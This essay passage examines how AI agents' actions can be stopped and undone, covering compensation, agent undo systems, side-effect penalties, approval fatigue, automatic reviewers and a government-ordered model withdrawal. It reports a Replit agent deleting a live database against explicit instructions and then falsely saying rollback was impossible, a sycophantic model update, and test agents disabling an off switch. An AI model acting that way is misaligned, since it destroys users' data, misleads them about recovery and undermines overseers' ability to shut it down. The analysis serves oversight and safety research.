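Compensation can also leave traces. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that it guarantees a consistent state, but not necessarily the state that would have existed without the original action. For instance, when a flight booking is cancelled, a traveller who had seen that the flight was full may already have booked with another airline. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second letter explaining the problem, and for a cheque by telling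 the bank to stop payment. They admit that it may be impossible to compensate for firing a missile. A compensating action can also contain an error, leaving the system unable to finish or cancel the task until a person steps in.

### One task, four steps

Suppose a supplier raises its prices. The office agent edits the company's price list, updates the supplier's record in a shared database, pays an invoice at the new price, and emails the supplier to confirm. The bank still holds each payment for 30 minutes.

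| Step | Class | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the price list, a file nobody else has opened | Reversible | Restore the snapshot | Nothing |
| Update the shared record | Compensable | Write the old price back | Decisions that colleagues made using the new price |
| Pay the invoice | Compensable for 30 minutes, then final | Cancel the payment during the hold | After the hold, a loss unless the supplier agrees to repay |
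| Email the supplier | Final | Nothing recalls it, though a second email can correct it | Whatever the supplier learned or did |

The order of the steps matters. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others. If the agent sends the email first, there is a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.98³) that at least one of the three later steps fails and leaves the supplier with a false confirmation. If it sends the email last and any step fails, the company can still undo the completed steps, as long as the agent reaches the email step before the bank's hold ends.

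This works because the task has only one step that can't be undone as soon as it is taken. If the agent had to email two suppliers, the second email could fail after the first had been sent. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) accept in *Atomix* that software placed between an agent and its tools can't make irreversible actions in different services succeed or fail together.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for non-compensable ones. That is sensible, but a fixed label can be wrong. The payment changes class after 30 minutes, and a file edit cannot be undone if nobody kept the old version.

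### Undo systems built for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early undo system for agents. It argues that people judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will carry it out, so the agent should act first and the user should then check the result and reverse it if it is wrong. The system could, for example, copy an email before deleting it. Where no undo exists, GoEX limits the damage, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. The argument is good for reversible actions, but a user who checks an email after it has been sent cannot take it back.

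Newer systems combine several techniques. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that agents can use to change databases. It saves the old values in the same transaction as each change, so the change can't happen without the saved copy. To roll back, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order and restores the agent's local files and running programs. It rejects any command that it can't compensate for. Guo and colleagues found that this added only 1% to 3% to the time agents took for system and database administration. However, databases are the only outside service the prototype covers, and the design assumes that nobody else changes the same data before the rollback, which was not true in the airline example.

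*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked the whole task. Like the monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model, it can catch a harmful combination of routine steps, such as reading a log that contains a secret key and then sending colleagues a summary of it. In the researchers' test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before any harmful action took effect, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. Undoing local changes took about 4 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues tested both Cordon and the adapted methods themselves, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

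Mohammadi and colleagues built a system that lets refundable bookings go through at once but holds emails and money transfers until the rest of the task has settled. In customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), while most alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint did almost as well, with 16 of 30. The system's advantage over checkpoints appears in a separate test on irreversible emails, where it blocked all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones, though this depends on someone having labelled email as irreversible.

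Holding actions back also doesn't suit every task. If the office agent needs a supplier's answer before it can continue, it has to email the supplier partway through, and after that the company can no longer undo the whole task.

Reports from outside the laboratory are much less encouraging. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public evidence on 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. The mechanism fully recovered the run in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the other 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint fully worked in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. One person who used the undo command in Aider, a coding tool, lost their own unsaved work along with the agent's bad edit. In another tool, Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

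These figures are not failure rates, because most of the evidence comes from pages where users report faults and rarely mention that undo worked. The findings about what the tools offer are more reliable. None of the 38 systems in practical use could compensate for an agent's actions in outside services. Of the 12 research systems, which offer the strongest guarantees, 11 had been tested only on benchmarks. Records of what the agent had done helped more than snapshots did. They led to full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and failed outright in none, because people could use them to find and repair the fault.

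Research on agents with lasting memory has a similar gap. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) include any form of rollback, and the rarest form is reversing effects on the outside world.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it worked.

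Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin could easily have believed the agent's claim that it was not and given up. Staff should therefore learn what they can restore by practising restores, not by asking the agent. They should also keep backups where the agent has no permission to delete them, because data cannot be recovered if a command erases both the data and its only copy.

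### Penalising the loss of options

Undo systems repair an action afterwards. An agent might also learn to avoid doing irreversible damage in the first place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to train this with a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The aim is for an agent to walk around a vase instead of breaking it, but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

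One simple penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to a chosen comparison state, called the baseline. If it can't, the penalty is 1 whether it has broken one vase or a hundred, so after breaking the first vase, the agent has no reason to spare the others.

Relative reachability takes the amount of damage into account. For every possible state *s*, it compares how reachable *s* is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the agent's current state, and averages the losses:

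penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of states. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach a state with certainty and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are four states, all reachable from the baseline, and an action cuts off two of them. The penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the action cut off only one, the penalty would be 0.25.

With β set to 10, the agent loses 5 points for an action with a penalty of 0.5, so an agent that would gain 1 point from a shortcut through the vase goes around it. If breaking the eggs has the same penalty but the omelette is worth 50 points, the agent still makes the omelette. With β at 200, it would lose 100 points for breaking the eggs, so it doesn't make the omelette.

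The choice of baseline turns out to be difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tested three on small boards where a simple agent moves from square to square:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent interferes with other people's changes. It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work. It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to fall. |
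| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores damage that inaction would also have caused. A driver who stops steering crashes, so spilling coffee in the car counts for nothing. |

The last baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. It still needs an adjustment for delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks only after the agent has put it on a belt. The penalty therefore compares how events would unfold if the agent did nothing more.

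Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, uses goals instead of states. It measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal in a set. Suppose an action changes the best achievable scores on three goals from 10, 5 and 2 to 6, 5 and 6. The average change is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. Counting only the loss would give about 1.3. Including gains penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve a goal, which discourages it from gaining power it doesn't need.

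This difference affected shutdown in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, where the agent could disable an off switch. With the "never acted" baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, probably because staying on preserves options. Agents penalised for both losses and gains left it alone. But a penalty on gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

Both measures require knowing what each action leads to, which is rarely possible outside a small board. In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed learning reversibility from experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes their estimator as predicting whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. Recordings show vases breaking but never becoming whole again, so breaking a vase looks irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for covering only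 a fixed stretch of time and using one cut-off for every situation. An estimator limited to one week, for example, would treat a refund that takes 30 days as impossible.

### Reversible harm and irreversible good

A penalty for irreversibility can miss serious harm. If the office agent withholds everyone's wages for a week and then pays them in full, the company's accounts end up correct. The penalty can account for the harm only if the description of the state includes staff who couldn't pay their rent. It can also miss the invasion of privacy when someone reads a colleague's medical file, because reading the file doesn't change it.

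Many useful actions are irreversible. Nobody can take back a vaccination or a warning that people have read. An agent that refused every irreversible action couldn't send an email. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when an agent lets the deadline for an insurance claim pass, but a measure that uses inaction as its baseline assigns no penalty to waiting.

Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, so losing a trivial option counts as much as losing a vital one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. That might help, but it makes the penalty depend on people's values again, which a general measure was meant to avoid. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is impractical for large environments. An environment described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. These measures are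 more useful today for explaining what a good penalty would need than for controlling a language model with access to email.

### Model rollback and released weights

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said that some of its testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because other tests looked good.

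OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the old weights and ran the model on computers it controlled. The rollback changed what ChatGPT wrote from then on, but it could not reverse any decision that a user had already made on the flattering model's advice.

A developer that has released a model's weights can't withdraw them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but that had no effect on files people had already saved. A developer can publish a better version or change the licence for future downloads, but anyone who has the old file can still run it.

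Releasing a model's weights is final, but that alone doesn't make it a bad decision. Researchers can then study the model without permission, and users don't lose it if its developer goes bankrupt or another country's government orders access cut off. Because release is final, the tests have to come first. A developer can offer a model as an online service for a year and then release the weights, but if it releases the weights first, the service won't give it control over the model.

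Developers can also make retirement reversible by storing the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Deletion is permanent, and a later researcher might need the old model to learn why it behaved as it did. Stored weights still need suitable chips and software to run. They could also be stolen, so keeping a dangerous model is safer only if the storage is secure. OpenAI encrypted the weights of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, rather than deleting them or storing them unencrypted.

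### Changes in society

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who had become attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. This was easy because the weights still existed, but OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse the attachment.

Such changes usually become harder to reverse over time. A month after handing its payments to an AI agent, a company can probably call its clerks back. After five years, the clerks have other jobs, nobody has trained new ones, and suppliers may have rebuilt their own systems around the agent. The company can still switch the agent off in seconds, but it may then have no way to make payments.

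Information is even harder to take back. If the office agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the company can apologise, pay damages and negotiate new prices, but the competitor will still know the old ones.

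## What the ability to stop and undo costs in use

A company that can no longer pay its suppliers without an AI agent may hesitate to switch the agent off, even when it should. More generally, usefulness seems to conflict with the ability to stop and undo:

1. A system is more useful the more it may do without asking and the more people can rely on it.
2. The more it does without asking, the more it has done before anyone stops it.
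3. The more people rely on it, the more a stop costs them and the longer they put it off.
4. A more useful system is therefore harder to stop and to undo.

Each of the three premises holds only within limits. The first depends on the agent's accuracy. An agent that pays invoices without asking saves work if it pays the right accounts, but if one payment in fifty goes to the wrong account, having a clerk check them probably makes the agent more useful. The second matters little when actions are easy to reverse, since restoring last night's copy of a file takes as long after a hundred edits as after one. The third assumes that people have no replacement for the system. A company that can move its work to another model within an hour loses little by stopping the one it uses.

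The ability to undo can even make a system more useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode the coding agent may edit files in the user's project without waiting for a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Usefulness conflicts most with the ability to stop and undo when an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email, or when nobody can replace the system quickly.

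### The cost of asking first

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This kept the user in charge, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that it also meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic also worries about "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving.

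Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93%. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they exercise judgement over larger questions.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Each tester worked through a coding session in a test environment, and partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks actions before they run, blocked the same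 commands in 937 cases (89%).

The automatic reviewer missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a person to the automatic review would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers knew they were in a study and were not protecting their own work, so programmers guarding a live database may well do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss on these grounds, although people who click quickly also reach fifty requests sooner.

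Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn the control off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at least once bypassed the requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

Suppose an agent asks its user to approve every command, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the user spends 10 seconds on each request and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The user then spends about 20 hours answering 7,350 requests for each dangerous command caught. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 20 commands in every 1,000 that would be hard to undo, and that the dangerous one is always among them. Each catch then takes about 25 minutes. The user might also catch a larger share of the dangerous commands because there are fewer requests to read.

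Among Anthropic's business customers, users of automatic review submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This supports the idea that an agent is more useful when it asks less, but the size of the effect is uncertain. People who chose automatic review may already have been more productive, and more changes don't necessarily make better software.

An automatic reviewer makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. If every mistaken block ended the session, a task of 500 actions would have only about a 13% chance of finishing. Claude Code avoids this by telling the agent to look for a safer way to proceed, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic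 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A sandbox also reduces the number of permission requests, by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. The user decides which folders and network addresses the agent may reach, and the agent works freely within those limits. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the wider network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation, as Anthropic concedes.

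### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Approvals burden people every day, whereas relying on a system causes problems only when it stops. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

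On 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

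The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using both models unless the company obtained a licence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were unavailable by about 10 pm.

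#### The case for and against the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials reportedly feared unauthorised Chinese access. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) reports a similar complaint from a senior official.

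Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if governments recalled models for such narrow failures, every developer would have to stop releasing new ones. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to a person close to Anthropic, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

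Anthropic later used other models to try to reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the report, and every model it tried succeeded, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from anyone. The tests don't resolve the broader worry, since Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many tasks.

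The government's process also had weaknesses. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). The legal basis was untested too. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A government that relies on such a power can't be sure that courts will allow it again.

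In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the government's evidence but still thinks Anthropic should have complied at once. He thinks Amazon's researchers had not really defeated the safeguards, but that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline for a good reason, with some deference when it claims an emergency. That seems sensible for a withdrawal of a day or two, during which the company could present its evidence, but it is harder to defend for one that lasts weeks.

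#### What users lost

When access ended, automated work stopped mid-task and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The switch to Chinese models was an odd result, because the order that ended access had cited the danger from China.

Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion complained of losing the tool central to its development "instantaneously". According to The Next Web (2026), it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company can't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension.

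Fable 5 had been public for little more than three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, so Legion almost certainly still knew how to work without it. Anthropic's other models also kept working. Legion's competitors lost Fable 5 too, so the withdrawal put Legion at a disadvantage only against companies that could do better with other models.

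#### The return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Perez calls this a structured reopening, in which each stage depended on evidence, and notes that present rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing on how to restart it.

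Users still bear part of the burden. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Claude then sends those requests to an older model.

A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model within hours if it holds the weights and is willing to comply. Users lost access less than five hours after the written order, but restoring it took 19 days. Most of the harm from a mistaken stop may therefore come from the time it takes to agree that restarting is safe. The withdrawal was also far broader than the order required. If Anthropic had verified its users' nationality beforehand, it could have kept serving Americans, though the checks would have reduced users' privacy.

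The June order was an easy test in other ways. Neither model resisted, and Fable 5 was too new for anyone to have built a business around it. If companies had relied on it for three years to run payroll and customer service, the same order would have done much more damage, and officials might have waited longer to issue it. Even after three days, Anthropic did not withdraw the model until it was legally ordered to, which fits the premise that people put off costly stops.

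### What the option to stop is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Development is irreversible, but anyone who preserves the area can still develop it later. If people may learn more about the area's value in the meantime, preserving it has extra value because they can act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, or option value for short. It exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

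The same reasoning applies to a company deciding how to use an AI system over two periods. It can integrate the system fully, which earns 10 points a period, but if a fault appears in the second period it loses 40 points instead. Or it can keep a fallback, which reduces earnings to 8 a period but lets it stop the system at no loss. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the totals are:

| Deployment | No fault | Fault in second period | Average |
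|---|---|---|---|
| Full integration | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 20 − 50*p* |
| With a fallback | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 16 − 8*p* |

The averages are equal when 42*p* = 4, so the fallback is better once *p* exceeds about 9.5%. At a fault probability of 5%, full integration averages 17.5 and the fallback averages 15.6. At 20%, full integration averages 10 and the fallback averages 14.4.

All this assumes that the stop works. Suppose it fails in a share *q* of faults, and that the company then loses 40 points, just as it would with full integration. The fallback's average falls to 16 − 8*p* − 40*pq*, and it is better only when

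*p* > 4 ÷ (42 − 40*q*)

| Chance that the stop fails | The fallback is better once the fault probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 33.3% |
| 95% or more | Never |

A moderately reliable stop keeps most of its value, but a company with a very unreliable one gives up 2 points a period and gets almost nothing in return. Rehearsing the stop is therefore valuable. If the probability of a fault is 20%, reducing the chance that the stop fails from 50% to 10% is worth 40 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 3.2 points. Yet Kiteworks found that most organisations in its survey had no tested way to stop a running agent.

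The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If 35 of the 40 points fall on other people, the company's own average from full integration is 20 − 15*p*, so it prefers full integration until the fault probability exceeds 57%. When everyone's losses are counted, the fallback is better once the probability exceeds 9.5%. A company that ignores harm to others will therefore invest too little in a working stop, which is a reason to require companies by law to keep one.

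These figures show that a company has to estimate how likely a fault is, how much it would cost and who would bear that cost, and how often the stop would fail. The company can't use the figures to decide what to do, because nobody knows *p* for a new kind of AI system.

### Keeping the benefits and the stop

Companies can reduce the conflict in several ways, each with its own cost:

| Measure | What people give up | When it fails |
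|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible steps | A wait before each of these steps | Someone has classed a final step as reversible |
| Staged release | Early access for people outside the first group | The fault is too rare to appear in a small group |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Some working time at each rehearsal | The emergency differs from the rehearsal |
| Second supplier | The cost of another contract and more testing | One cause removes both models |
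| Manual fallback | Staff time spent staying in practice | There is too much work to do by hand |

Staged release can beat both choices in the two-period example. The company keeps a fallback in the first period while it tests the system, and fully integrates the system in the second period only if it finds no fault. If the test catches every fault, the average is 18 − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of a fault. This beats keeping the fallback in both periods unless a fault is certain, and beats immediate full integration once *p* exceeds 5%. When *p* is 10%, staged release beats a permanent fallback as long as the test finds more than 55% of faults.

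The small first group in a staged release may not find rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million sessions, 100 organisations that each run 100 sessions a day will see it about once in 100 days. A public service with 10 million sessions a day would see it about ten times on its first day. Staged release is a good way to catch common faults, but the developer still has to be able to withdraw the model after everyone has it.

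A second supplier protects a company against the failure of the first. If each service is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are unavailable only 0.01% of the time. But government orders could make two equally powerful models unavailable for the same reason. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government. An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests using older models, which governments are less likely to disable and which often do the job as well for less money.

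The replacement also has to suit the work. In its advice on the June withdrawal, the consultancy Gartner told companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to other Claude models. It recommended choosing an approved alternative for each task and pausing tasks that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. It also recommended ranking affected processes by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model, and starting with the most important and autonomous ones.

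Automatic switching can also defeat a safety shutdown. If a garbled spreadsheet causes the office agent to pay the wrong accounts and the provider cuts it off, a harness that immediately switches to another supplier's model may resume the same payments. The company should therefore require a person to approve the switch whenever the first model stopped for safety reasons rather than because of an ordinary outage.

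A manual fallback is the only measure in the table that still works if every AI service stops. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients. The practice might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. The practice probably couldn't recover its losses under the contract, because Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for losses from suspending a service that has become unlawful to provide. Staff could keep up their skills by handling clients without the agent one day a month. If the agent saves 100 hours over 21 working days, this would take about 5 extra hours a month.

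### The harm that delay can do

Stopping or delaying a system also harms people who would have benefited from it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. Axios reports that OpenAI objected to making this the normal process because the delay keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Moussouris made a similar point about Fable 5, arguing that defenders need help finding software flaws to keep pace with attackers.

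The objection is sound, even though OpenAI and Anthropic profit from early release. Suppose a hospital's security team would have used Fable 5 to find a flaw on the fifth day of the withdrawal, and criminals exploit that flaw on the tenth. Restoring the model on the nineteenth day doesn't undo the attack. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because it keeps the other choice available, but any permanent losses from waiting have to count against it. If the cautious deployment in the two-period example permanently loses a further 4 points, the fault probability above which it is the better choice rises from 9.5% to about 19%.

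Withdrawing a model only delays many of its benefits. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. A company that waited 19 days for the model would still have finished the same job well over a month sooner than by hand. A 19-day withdrawal does much more damage to work with a deadline, such as fixing a flaw before an attacker finds it.

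Staged access also spreads the loss unevenly. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, while foreign partners had to wait. Whoever decides the order of access should therefore consider who faces the most urgent danger as well as who seems most trustworthy.

Clear rules for stopping could reduce some of these losses. Gary Barlet of Illumio argues in ITPro that uncertainty often slows adoption more than regulation does, because organisations invest more readily once they know the requirements. The June case partly supports his argument, because customers could not predict the order or the conditions for ending it.

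Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the scale would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the method in Amazon's report would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools. If independent testers had scored the method, the government might have decided within days whether the danger justified keeping the models offline.
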